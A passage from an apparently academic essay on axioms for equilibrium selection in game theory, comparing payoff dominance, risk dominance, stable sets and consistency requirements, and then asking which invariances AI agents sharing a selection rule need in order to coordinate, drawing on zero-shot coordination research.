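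Suppose a player values each unit of the other player's payoff at a tenth of a unit of her own. In the game with the small gain, if the other player chooses a, she earns 11 more by also choosing a and gives the other 14 more. If the other chooses b, choosing a costs her 13 and the other 10. She therefore prefers a when the probability that the other chooses a is above 14/26.4, or about 53 per cent, almost the same as the 54 per cent that applies if she cares only about her own money. In the game with the large gain, choosing a gives the other player 84 more in the first case and 60 more in the second. Her utility gains from choosing a are then 11 + 8.4 and −13 + 6, and her threshold falls to 7/26.4, or about 27 per cent. The two games have the same best replies in money but quite different ones in utility. A modest concern for the other player is enough to explain why more people choose a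 when the gain is large, even if everyone respects best-reply invariance.

Risk attitudes could also make utility differ from money, but they don't seem to explain much. In some sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues paid players in percentage points of a chance to win $35. For someone who maximises expected utility and cares only about her own prize, each additional point is worth the same, so risk aversion should have no effect. Players behaved much as they did when paid in money. But players paid this way may still care about each other's chances of winning. Also, no two of the sixteen games have the same best replies.

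People may instead want only the money but expect different things of each other when the payoffs change. A player may think that a partner who stands to gain 71 from reaching (a, a) is more likely to try for it than one who stands to gain 1. This would challenge the weakest step in the argument for best-reply invariance, the assumption that the other player's preference between equilibria is no evidence about what he will do.

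An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling each player the exact probability that her partner will choose a, and making sure she believes it. If the bonus still changes her choice at a given probability, it must have changed how much she values the outcomes or how carefully she chooses. If it doesn't, but her expectations differ between the games when she isn't told the probability, the effect comes from her beliefs. Without such data, the existing experiments show only that the axiom fails to predict how people play for money.

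Even if beliefs explain the whole effect, it is not clear that best-reply invariance is wrong as advice. In the last round of Kendall's experiment, the best choice against a random participant was b in the game with the small gain, where only 50 per cent chose a, below the threshold of 54 per cent. It was a in the game with the large gain, where 88 per cent chose a. Good advice for someone facing these participants therefore depends on the size of the gain. But the participants had no common rule to follow, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what to expect from players who all follow the same rule.

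## Which of the remaining requirements can be combined?

Giving up best-reply invariance removes the contradiction in G(c), but the remaining requirements still conflict. Payoff dominance is incompatible with subgame consistency, and a slightly stricter efficiency requirement is incompatible with isomorphism invariance. If a rule always recommends a single equilibrium, its recommendation must also depend on some changes in a game's description that look as harmless as the fines.

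### Two agreements of equal value

The options a and b in the earlier matching game can be seen as two possible agreements, worth 1 to each player if both name the same one and 0 otherwise. Isomorphism invariance requires selecting the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2, although (a, a) and (b, b) would each give both players 1.

This outcome does not violate payoff dominance, which applies only when one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others. Here two equilibria tie for best. But the reason for the axiom was that rational players should not settle for less when all of them can have more. That seems to support a stronger requirement, *efficiency*, under which a rule never selects an equilibrium if another equilibrium gives every player more. Efficiency allows only (a, a) or (b, b) in this game, and isomorphism invariance excludes both, so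 no selection rule satisfies the two requirements together.

A weaker version of payoff dominance is compatible with isomorphism invariance. It requires only that no equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries gives every player more than the solution does. Among these symmetric equilibria, one with the largest sum of payoffs meets this requirement.

Suppose the players can also name a third agreement, c, which is worth 0.9 to each. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure starts with (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c) as candidates. The first two payoff-dominate the third but are tied with each other, so the procedure replaces them with the mixture in which each player names a or b with equal probability. It then brings back (c, c), compares it with this mixture, which is worth 0.5 to each player, and selects (c, c). The worst agreement becomes the solution because it is the only one the players can single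 out without using names. If c were worth 0.4, the procedure would select the mixture because it would give the players more.

### Payoff dominance in the subgame and in the whole game

In van Damme's earlier three-player game, player 3 either stops, which gives everyone 1, or lets players 1 and 2 each choose a or b. The payoffs are then (2, 2, 2) if both choose a, (3, 3, 0) if both choose b, and 0 for everyone if they differ. If payoff dominance applies in the subgame, it selects (b, b), where players 1 and 2 do best. Subgame consistency then requires (b, b) in the whole game too, so player 3 stops.

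In the whole game, if player 3 goes on with positive probability, players 1 and 2 must play one of the subgame's equilibria, which give him 2, 0 or 0.72. He goes on only if he expects at least 1, so the only equilibrium in which he goes on is the one with (a, a), where everyone gets 2. In every other equilibrium he stops and everyone gets 1. The equilibrium with (a, a) therefore payoff-dominates all the others, and payoff dominance requires the rule to select it. But a rule cannot prescribe both (a, a) and (b, b) in the same subgame, so no selection rule satisfies both payoff dominance and subgame consistency in every game.

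Player 3 prefers (a, a) in the subgame, so (b, b) is not better for everybody, but he has already moved and cannot affect what the others do. Jean-François Mertens formulated a *small worlds* requirement for such cases: if a group's payoffs do not depend on anyone outside it, outsiders should not affect the group's solution. Even if we counted player 3's preference, it would only prevent payoff dominance from applying. Risk dominance would then choose (b, b), because the product of the deviation losses is 9 there and 4 at (a, a).

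Harsanyi and Selten's procedure avoids the contradiction because it decomposes the game before comparing payoffs. It solves the cell formed by players 1 and 2, fixes (b, b), and then finds that player 3 should stop. It never compares the equilibrium worth 2 with the one worth 1, because the one worth 2 is no longer available when it reaches player 3's choice.

The consistency axioms can have the same effect with only two players. Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They see the result and then play G(0). Under subgame consistency, G(0) has the same solution whatever happened before, and that solution gives each player at most 4. Truncation consistency replaces G(0) with these solution payoffs, which adds a constant to each player's payoffs in the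 prisoner's dilemma. Both players therefore defect, and each gets at most 5 in total.

The players could each get 6 in an equilibrium where both cooperate and then play (a, a), but play (b, b) if either has defected. A player who defects gets 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 2 + 4 = 6. This equilibrium requires the solution of G(0) to depend on the past, which subgame consistency forbids. Every selection rule that satisfies both consistency axioms therefore violates efficiency here, whether it compares equilibria by payoffs or by risk.

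In 1987 Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a different approach, *coalition-proof* equilibrium, which rules out an agreement if some group can gain by deviating together and no smaller group within it would then want to deviate again. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 can move together from (a, a) to (b, b), and neither would then deviate alone, so the equilibrium worth 2 to everyone is not coalition-proof. Van Damme notes that this argument also holds if all three players choose at the same time. However, some games with more than two players have no coalition-proof equilibrium, so the concept cannot supply a rule for all games.

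### Strategies that add nothing new

Kohlberg and Mertens asked in 1986 what properties a self-enforcing agreement should have. They argued, among other things, that the solution should stay the same if we add a coin toss between two of a player's strategies to her list as a strategy of its own, because she could already toss the coin herself. We can call this requirement *indifference to redundant strategies*.

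It has surprising consequences when combined with backward induction. Take the earlier game in which player 1 can choose a sure 2, leaving player 2 with 0, or play the battle of the sexes. We now add a redundant strategy m, in which player 1 takes the 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise plays on and chooses a. We can write the enlarged game so that she first decides whether to take the 2 outright. If she does not, the players face this subgame:

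| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays m** | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |

Strategy m gives player 1 more than b whatever player 2 does, so she will not play b. Player 2 does better with a against both a and m. Player 1 therefore turns down the sure 2 and plays a, which gives her 3. This is the only outcome of backward induction. Since m is redundant, the original game must have the same solution.

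If player 2 has the outside option instead, the same argument with the roles exchanged leads to (b, b), where he gets 3. So a rule that satisfies both requirements must select different equilibria in the battle of the sexes depending on who turned down the outside option of 2, and it cannot also solve this subgame the same way wherever it occurs. Forward induction led to the same result earlier, but this derivation assumes nothing about what player 2 infers. It uses only the premise that listing a gamble the player could already make is irrelevant.

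Dropping subgame consistency would not be enough to save a single answer. Suppose player 1 can leave, or choose between x and y while player 2 chooses between l and r:

| | Player 2 plays l | Player 2 plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays x** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 should leave. If she stays, the game that follows has only one equilibrium, in which player 2 plays l with probability 1/2, so backward induction requires him to do that. Suppose she can also choose a gamble in which she leaves with probability 1/4 and otherwise plays x. The gamble gives her 1.25 against l and 0.5 against r, which is better than x in both cases. She then chooses between y and the gamble, and is indifferent only if player 2 plays l with probability 2/7. Backward induction in the enlarged game therefore requires him to play l with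 probability 2/7 instead of 1/2.

Van Damme shows that other gambles of this kind give every probability between 0 and 1/2, and that gambles between leaving and y give those between 1/2 and 1. If the solution must survive the addition of any gamble, it therefore has to include all of player 2's strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution should be a *set* of equilibria. In this game, player 1 leaves in every equilibrium in the set, so the outcome is still definite.

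Another way to keep a definite recommendation is to let it depend on context. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe a theory in which game theorists all agree on a single recommendation for each player, but that recommendation may depend on real-life features that the model leaves out. Such a theory can recommend (a, a) after player 1 has turned down the 2 and (b, b) after player 2 has done so. But it gives up the principle that a game's solution depends only on its mathematical structure, which was Harsanyi and Selten's reason for wanting subgame consistency.

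### What stable sets can and cannot settle

Kohlberg and Mertens call a set of equilibria *stable* if, whatever small mistakes the players make, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. In the battle of the sexes, each of the three equilibria is a stable set by itself. Player 1's outside option removes every solution except the one in which she plays on and gets 3.

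Under stability, a player can gain from having an option she doesn't use. Suppose that before the battle of the sexes, player 1 can burn one unit of her own payoff while player 2 watches. Burning and then choosing b gives her at most 0, but she can guarantee herself 0.75 by not burning and choosing a with probability 1/4. So if she burns, player 2 should expect a and play a, which gives her 2. Not burning and then choosing b gives her at most 1, which is less than 2, so player 2 should also expect a if she does not burn. She therefore gets 3 without burning anything. If only player 2 can burn, he gets 3. Van Damme reports that these are the only stable outcomes of the two games. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, each player still expects 0.75 when one of them can burn payoff.

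The sets also have to allow for doubts about rationality. Van Damme discusses a game in which player 1 can take 1, leaving player 2 with nothing, or pass. Player 2 can then take 2, leaving player 1 with nothing, or pass. If both pass, player 1 chooses between 4 for herself and nothing for player 2, and 3 for each. By backward induction, player 2 would take the 2, so player 1 takes the 1 at once. If the solution contained only this equilibrium, the plan "pass, then take 4" would give player 1 0, less than the 1 she can take. Kohlberg and Mertens require that deleting such a plan should not upset the solution. But without it, player 2 knows that passing gives him 3, so he passes, and player 1 does better by passing too. The solution must therefore include a strategy in which player 2 passes with probability 1/4. The plan then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1, the same as taking the 1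 at once, so it can't be deleted.

Kohlberg and Mertens's original definition of a stable set did not guarantee backward induction. Faruk Gul found a three-player game in which player 3 can take a payoff of 2 or continue playing with the other two. In the only equilibrium that satisfies backward induction, he continues and has an expected payoff of 2.75, but one stable set contains only equilibria in which he takes the 2. Mertens later strengthened the definition using tools from topology. Under his version, every solution contains a backward-induction equilibrium, redundant strategies do not affect the solutions, and best-reply invariance holds.

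Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, impose three axioms on a theory whose solutions are connected sets of equilibria. Every solution must contain a *quasi-perfect* equilibrium, in which each player chooses optimally at every point given that the others may make small mistakes. The solutions must not change when certain strategically irrelevant dominated strategies are added, or when strategically irrelevant players are added. They prove that under these axioms every solution of a sequential game must contain a stable set in Mertens's sense, except when the payoffs are exceptional. The theorem allows any finite number of players, extending their earlier result for two-player games.

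Stronger invariance axioms also cover added strategies and players that are irrelevant only as long as everyone keeps to the original game. Under these axioms, the solutions must instead contain *essential* sets, which are robust to small changes in all payoffs, not only to mistakes. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because essential sets can include dominated strategies. They acknowledge that checking stability in an application is "a forbidding task" and suggest shortcuts such as removing dominated strategies step by step.

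These results do not help players choose an equilibrium in G(0), where (a, a) and (b, b) are each a stable set. The axioms exclude equilibria that depend on implausible plans, but players need another criterion to choose between two sound equilibria.

### When one player is already committed

Suppose a rule selects an equilibrium for a game with several players, and some of them commit to their part of it. The others now face a smaller game, and *reduced-game consistency* requires the rule to select the same strategies for them as before. Those strategies always form a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game, because a best reply to the others' strategies remains one when some of those strategies are fixed. The requirement is much harder for a selection rule to meet, because the rule must also select that equilibrium over any others in the smaller game.

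We add to G(0) a player 3 who chooses between L and R at the same time as the others. Under L, players 1 and 2 get their usual payoffs. Under R, each of them gets 1 for choosing b and 0 for choosing a. Player 3 always gets 1 from L. He gets 2 from R if player 1 chooses a and 0 otherwise.

This game has only one equilibrium. If player 1 chooses a with positive probability, she must expect player 2 to choose a with a probability of at least 2/3, since R only makes a less attractive. Player 2 then also chooses a with positive probability, so she must choose a with a probability of at least 2/3 too. If both choose a that often, R gives player 3 at least 4/3, so he always chooses it. Then b is better for players 1 and 2, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from player 2 leads to the same contradiction, so both choose b and player 3 chooses L.

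Now suppose that R instead gives players 1 and 2 each a payoff of 1 for choosing a and 0 for choosing b, and gives player 3 a payoff of 4 if player 1 chooses b and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning leaves only the equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 choose a and player 3 chooses L.

In both games, if player 3 commits to L, the remaining game is G(0). Reduced-game consistency therefore requires the solution of G(0) to be (b, b) because of the first game and (a, a) because of the second. No rule that selects a single solution can satisfy both requirements, regardless of how it treats risk and payoffs, and a rule that allows several solutions must include both (a, a) and (b, b).

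Norde and colleagues proved in 1996, as van Damme reports, that any Nash equilibrium of any game can be made the only equilibrium of some larger game. They concluded that the full set of Nash equilibria is the only solution concept that provides at least one solution for every game, selects all the best options when there is only one player, and satisfies reduced-game consistency. Requiring all three properties therefore excludes every refinement of Nash equilibrium and every selection rule.

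Whether this counts against selection depends on how convincing reduced-game consistency is. One argument for it is that players 1 and 2 expect L in the larger game anyway, so announcing it tells them nothing new. But in the game whose solution is (b, b), they have a reason not to expect a of each other, because if they both intended a, player 3 would do better with R, and a would then be a mistake. Player 3's commitment to L removes that reason. Cell consistency is a weaker requirement. It applies only if outsiders cannot affect the insiders' choices, so it does not apply here, where R changes the best replies of players 1 and 2.

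Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, reaches a similar conclusion by varying the strategies and keeping the players fixed. One of his axioms requires a rule to include any combination in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. Another, *merging consistency*, requires any combination that solves two smaller games to also solve the larger game formed by combining their strategy lists.

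These two axioms imply that (b, b) is in the solution of G(0). If player 2 can play only b, then b is best for player 1, since it gives a payoff of 2 and a gives 0. So (b, b) solves that game, and by the same reasoning it solves the game in which player 1 can play only b. Merging the two games gives G(0), so (b, b) must solve G(0) as well. The same argument with a in place of b shows that (a, a) must also solve it. Crescenzi proves that every strict refinement of Nash equilibrium violates at least one of the two axioms. An advocate of payoff dominance will reject merging consistency, because neither of the smaller games used to justify (b, b) contains the outcome (a, a) that both players prefer.

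### Duplicated and dominated strategies in Harsanyi and Selten's theory

Harsanyi and Selten had to give up some of these requirements, but their own solution also depends on details that they could have ignored. Van Damme (1990), in *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories*, gives a symmetric game with these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
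|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Strategy B is never worse than A and sometimes better, so B weakly dominates A. Once we delete A, C weakly dominates B. Deleting B as well leaves only (C, C), where each player gets 1.

Now add the mistakes of probability ε that Harsanyi and Selten's procedure assumes, and suppose player 2 intends B. If he plays A by mistake, player 1 gets 3 more from B than from C. If he plays C by mistake, she gets 1 more from C. Otherwise B and C give her the same payoff, so B is better by 3ε − ε = 2ε. This makes (B, B) a strict equilibrium of the game with mistakes. (C, C) is also a strict equilibrium, and payoff dominance selects (B, B), where each player gets 2.

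Leaving out the payoff comparison does not cure the problem. Van Damme gives a second symmetric game, again with the row player's payoffs:

| | Other plays D | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play D** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play A** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Deleting dominated strategies removes D, then A, then B, and leaves (C, C), where each player gets 1. If players make small mistakes, (A, A) and (C, C) are the only strict equilibria. A player who alone switches to the other equilibrium's strategy loses close to 3 at (A, A) and 1 at (C, C), so risk dominance selects (A, A), where each player gets 3.

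How serious this is depends on how far one trusts repeated deletion. The selected strategies become dominated only after other strategies have been deleted, so a player who thinks the other might still play A or D by mistake has a reason to keep them. Hillas and Kohlberg find repeated deletion well motivated only when a single round removes weakly dominated strategies and later rounds remove only strictly dominated ones, which are worse in every case. Both (B, B) in the three-strategy game and (A, A) in the four-strategy game survive this procedure. The result of repeated deletion can also depend on the order of the steps. In the game where player 1 should leave, player 2 prefers l if x is deleted first and r if y is deleted first. For this reason Kohlberg and Mertens require only that a solution contain a solution of the smaller game.

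The dependence on duplicates is harder to defend. Van Damme's earlier example of it is the game where player 1 should leave. In that game, player 2 should play r if we list x twice and l if we list y twice.

Duplicates can also change what the players earn. Suppose we list C four times in the three-strategy game. Mistaken choices of C now have a total probability of 4ε, so C is better than B by 4ε − 3ε = ε against a player who intends B. The pair (B, B) is no longer an equilibrium of the game with mistakes, and the solution moves to (C, C), which halves each player's payoff.

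Harsanyi and Selten could have avoided this by merging identical strategies before adding the mistakes instead of afterwards. That would not help with redundant gambles, where the conflict affects every rule that recommends a single plan to each player and satisfies backward induction. The theory would also still depend on whether a game is written as a sequence of moves. Van Damme gives an example in which player 1 takes one option at her first move if the theory is applied to the sequential game, and the other if it is applied to the normal form.

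### Requirements and rules compared

The table below compares four approaches. "Payoff dominance first" is Harsanyi and Selten's solution, and "risk dominance only" is the same procedure without the payoff comparison. "Stable sets" refers to Mertens's version. In the last column, each Nash equilibrium is a solution by itself. "2×2 games" refers only to those with two strict equilibria.

Most entries follow from the examples above, but some need a further reason. Best replies determine the Nash equilibria, so the solution in the last column satisfies both invariance axioms. It also satisfies indifference to redundant strategies, because adding a gamble that is already available creates no new equilibrium behaviour. It fails backward induction and subgame consistency because it allows equilibria in which player 1 takes the sure 2 and the plans for the battle of the sexes are a for her and b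 for player 2, which is not an equilibrium of that game. It fails repeated deletion because (A, A) is an equilibrium of the three-strategy game.

Stable sets exclude equilibria that use dominated strategies, so they are a strict refinement of Nash equilibrium. By the theorem of Norde and colleagues, they therefore violate reduced-game consistency. They also violate subgame consistency, because their solutions to the battle of the sexes depend on whether a player has turned down an outside option.

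Risk dominance satisfies best-reply invariance in 2×2 games. In larger games the procedure relies on cells. A third player who decides whether a fine is in force can prevent two others from forming a cell without changing anyone's best replies.

| Requirement | Payoff dominance first | Risk dominance only | Stable sets | All Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
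| Isomorphism invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-reply invariance | No | In 2×2 games | Yes | Yes |
| Payoff dominance | In 2×2 games | No | No | No |
| Subgame consistency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Backward induction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indifference to redundant strategies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solution survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies | No | No | Yes | No |
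| Reduced-game consistency | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns differ only in the rows for best-reply invariance and payoff dominance, so giving up either axiom to keep the other does not satisfy any additional requirement in the table. The two rules that satisfy the requirements about redundant strategies and commitment do so by giving several answers, and in G(0) each selects both (a, a) and (b, b).

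## Which invariances could AI agents that share a selection rule demand?

Suppose two companies release AI agents that arrange deliveries with each other, and both build in the same selection rule. When the agents meet, each models the situation as a game, applies the rule to its own model and plays its part in the answer. They coordinate only if the rule gives matching answers for both models. This suggests that the invariance axioms for a shared rule should require it to ignore every difference that can arise between the agents' descriptions of the same situation, and no others.

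The principle is a proposal, not an established result. If the agents' descriptions of the game can differ by some change, such as a renaming, and the rule does not ignore that change, the agents will in some situations choose different equilibria even though both applied the rule correctly. A change that can never separate the two descriptions can't cause this problem. For example, if a third party publicly announces the fines in G(c), both agents solve the same game and can safely follow payoff dominance.

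The principle limits invariance because invariance can make coordination harder. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine players who each ask a different consultant for advice about the same game. In their example, four people around a table each choose one of four identical objects, and each wins $12 if all choose the same one. A consultant can't know how the others have labelled the objects, so each can only recommend choosing at random, and all four people match with probability 1/64. If the consultants shared one numbered drawing of the table, they could all recommend object 1. How much invariance the players need therefore depends on what their advisers have in common as well as on the payoffs.

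### Names of actions

Agents from different developers may well list the same actions in a different order or under different names. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning rule AI designers should agree on if their agents must cooperate in situations nobody can foresee. The agents train separately and then play together once, with no chance to adapt. One example is self-driving cars from different firms that meet in traffic.

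Their simplest case is the *lever game*. Two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, which is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, both get nothing. An agent trained by *self-play*, meaning with a copy of itself as the partner, learns to pull one of the levers worth 1 and always succeeds in training. Two agents trained separately this way choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average.

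*Other-play* changes the training by randomly renaming the partner's actions in each round, using only renamings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these renamings shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the tenth alone. An agent that pulls a lever worth 1 therefore matches its partner only one time in nine, even in training, whereas the tenth lever earns 0.9 every time. The agent learns to pull the tenth lever, as does any other agent trained this way.

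For the same reason, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure chose the agreement worth 0.9 over two tied agreements worth 1. Other-play turns this reasoning into a training method that also works in games too large to write as a table. Hu and colleagues tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained by other-play scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did, and they also did better with human partners in preliminary tests.

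An agent can respect a game's symmetries only if it knows them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that finding a game's symmetries is as hard in general as finding those of a network, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding a game's symmetries becomes easy under some restrictions on how the actions may be renamed. Once the symmetries are known, finding an equilibrium that respects them is no harder in the worst case than finding any equilibrium at all. In games where all players receive the same payoff, however, the best outcome is easy to read off the payoff table, while finding an equilibrium that respects the symmetries can require a difficult optimisation.

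Tewolde and colleagues also give an example in which respecting symmetry protects the players. In a version of the game of chicken, two cautious players get 0 each, a bold player gets 1 against a cautious one, who gets −1, and two bold players get −10 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player is cautious with probability 0.9 and expects 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. If each player instead picks the asymmetric equilibrium they like best, both are bold and get −10 each.

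### When symmetry leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule the designers could agree on, and that no designer would gain by abandoning it alone. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that the argument assumes a single best policy. They formalised the problem by giving each designer a randomly relabelled copy of the same game, and constructed a game in which other-play fails.

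In this game, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 in a round if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Without shared names for the levers, they can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each policy earns 0.5 on average, because the first round averages 0 and the second is worth 1 half the time and averages 0 otherwise, so other-play ranks the two policies equally. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average falls to −0.5.

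Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a function that ranks the tied policies. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights that all designers generate from the same random seed. They proved that other-play with such a tie-breaker is optimal for the relabelling problem. But they consider this solution unsatisfactory, because an agreed seed is the sort of arbitrary convention that designers who cannot coordinate beforehand are supposed to do without. They suggest that designers should be able to agree on general ideas for an algorithm but not on seeds, parameters or code, and they admit that the boundary is vague.

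A rule can also ignore too many differences. Treutlein and colleagues compare other-play with Harsanyi and Selten's theory in a version of the game with ten levers. Players who matched in the first round should repeat their choice, because with nine other levers they can no longer count on matching by switching. But Harsanyi and Selten's form of isomorphism invariance allows the levers to be renamed separately in each round. Players then cannot use a lever's history to single it out, so they must choose at random in the second round too. They earn −0.8 per round on average, or −1.6 in total, compared with a total of −0.7 under other-play.

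The representation principle supports other-play in this case. If the levers stay in place and both agents record which lever each of them pulled, then which lever is the same as before does not vary between descriptions of the situation. Subgame consistency causes the same loss, since it requires the players to treat the second round as a new game. Agents with a common record of the past may therefore have reason to reject both subgame consistency and the broad version of isomorphism invariance.

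Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, propose a shared rule, written in ordinary language, for agents built on large language models. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or off without penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall that blocks Bob's view of the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Models from different developers often assigned opposite meanings to the light, and changing the names of the signals or translating the game into German also changed what they did.

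Hayler and colleagues therefore added a *coordination-friendly definition* to every agent's instructions. It tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on a convention which could be swapped for an equivalent one. The agents then consistently removed the wall and earned a guaranteed 5. The definition helped less when agents wrote a whole strategy as code, narrowing the gap between their results with training partners and with strangers in only two of nine environments. It also made agents too cautious where they could have established a convention during play.

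None of these experiments can distinguish payoff dominance from risk dominance, because their players share a single reward. Suppose two players with a shared reward get A at (a, a) and a smaller B at (b, b), both strict equilibria. If only player 1 switches from (a, a), the reward falls to x, and if only player 2 does, it falls to y. A switch by one player from (b, b) leads to the same two outcomes, so x and y are both below B. The deviation losses are A − x and A − y at (a, a), and B − y and B − x at (b, b). The product of the losses is always larger at (a, a), so the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one. To test the conflict between the two axioms, researchers would have to give the agents different payoffs after a mismatch, as in G(0).

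### Payoff scales and duplicated actions

Developers may also use different payoff scales, such as dollars or a score out of 100. As the battle of the sexes showed, a rule that maximises the sum of payoffs depends on these scales, whereas payoff dominance and risk dominance do not. If every payoff is an amount of money in one agreed currency, the scales can't differ, and the agents could maximise the sum.

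Duplicated actions are likely when software compiles the list of options. One agent may list "order through the website" and "order through the app" separately, while the other lists only "order". Some rules depend on such lists, such as a rule that tells each player to choose the best reply to a partner who picks every listed action with equal probability. In G(0), this rule recommends b, which is worth 2.5 against 2 for a. If the list contains three versions of a and one of b, such a partner would choose a with probability 3/4. Then a is worth 3 and b is worth 2.75, so the rule recommends a.

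Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics hold that a strategy without meaningful labels should be identified only by its payoff consequences. Agents can do this by merging all actions that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the others do, before they use their shared selection rule.

Gambles between existing actions are harder to remove safely. An agent can easily calculate which listed actions have the same payoffs as a mixture of other actions, and delete them. But any rule that does this and gives a single answer will sometimes violate backward induction in the game as originally written. Developers can avoid the problem if they agree on a standard way of listing actions, so that one agent never includes gambles that the other leaves out. They also need to agree on whether to record the order of moves, because Harsanyi and Selten's solution may depend on it.

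### What the agents know about payoffs

Whether two descriptions can differ by an opponent-dependent shift depends on how the agents learn each other's payoffs. Suppose an agent has observed another player's choices in many encounters and worked out how much better one action is than the other, given what the partner does. In any G(c), the player gains 1 by choosing a instead of b if the partner chooses a, and gains 2 by choosing b instead of a if the partner chooses b. To write down a payoff table, the agent still has to fill in two unknown numbers, q and s:

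| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Play a** | q + 1 | s |
| **Play b** | q | s + 2 |

The player prefers (a, a) to (b, b) only if q is greater than s + 1, and the observations don't show whether it is. An agent that guesses q = 3 and s = 0 for both players, as in G(0), selects (a, a) by payoff dominance. An agent that guesses q = s = 0 for both, as in G(3), selects (b, b), so the two agents fail to coordinate if they meet. Risk dominance gives both agents the same answer, because the deviation losses are 1 and 2 whatever q and s are.

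Agents that know only such differences must therefore ignore shifts, so they cannot use any rule that relies on payoff dominance. By Tewolde and Conitzer's earlier result, best replies also determine a payoff table up to rescaling and such shifts, except in some larger games, where they leave more undetermined.

The same gap appears when a developer estimates payoffs by asking people which of two actions was better in the same circumstances. The developer can close it by also asking them to compare circumstances, for instance whether they would rather have both sides choose a or both choose b. In 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, this one comparison from each side is enough to apply payoff dominance.

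Agents that read complete payoffs from the same contract, however, can't have descriptions that differ by a shift, so the principle gives them no reason to ignore shifts. On this principle, the case for best-reply invariance depends on what agents know about each other's payoffs, whereas the earlier argument, that a maximiser needs to compare only her own strategies, applied to all players whatever they knew.

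### How much error each rule tolerates

Even agents that try to learn complete payoffs will make small errors, which can change the equilibrium selected by a rule that puts payoff dominance first. If player 2's payoff in G(0) when both play b is 3.9 instead of 2, both players still prefer (a, a), where each gets 4, so the rule selects (a, a). If that payoff is 4.1, player 2 prefers (b, b). The rule then uses risk dominance and selects (b, b), because the deviation losses are 1 and 1 at (a, a) and 2 and 4.1 at (b, b). Risk dominance alone selects (b, b) in both cases, because the product of the deviation losses at (b, b) is 7.8 or 8.2, compared with 1 at (a, a).

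Now suppose the true value is 4.1, but player 1's agent estimates it as 3.9. Under the rule that puts payoff dominance first, player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, which gives them 0 and 3. Both would have done better at either equilibrium. Under risk dominance, both play b and get 2 and 4.1.

Risk dominance is not always the more robust rule, though. Suppose the agents may misjudge any payoff in G(0) by up to e. The rule that puts payoff dominance first selects (a, a) as long as e is below 0.5, since (a, a) remains an equilibrium and both players still prefer it to (b, b). Risk dominance selects (b, b) only as long as e is below 0.25. At e = 0.25, the losses at (a, a) could seem as large as 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 and those at (b, b) as small as 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. In the version with x = 4, even the smallest error can change the selection under payoff dominance, whereas the selection under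 risk dominance stays the same for errors of up to about 0.44. Under either rule, a small error can change the selection when the payoffs are near a boundary where the selection switches. The rule that puts payoff dominance first has two such boundaries, because it also uses risk dominance when the players prefer different equilibria.

Small errors affect symmetry as well. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a game in which two players try to choose the same colour and get 12 each for matching on yellow, blue or green, and 10 each for matching on red. If both choose at random among the first three, they average 4 each, so red is the better choice. If the three payoffs are instead 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the symmetry disappears and one colour is best. But agents whose estimates are off by more than 0.1 may disagree about which colour is best. Tewolde and colleagues cite van Damme's argument that such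 slight uncertainty may be enough reason to choose red.

To coordinate, agents need shared estimates more than accurate ones. If both use the wrong value of 3.9 from a common database, both play a and get 4. Player 2 gets only 0.1 less than in the equilibrium it prefers, and neither player gains by deviating.

### False reports and paid shifts

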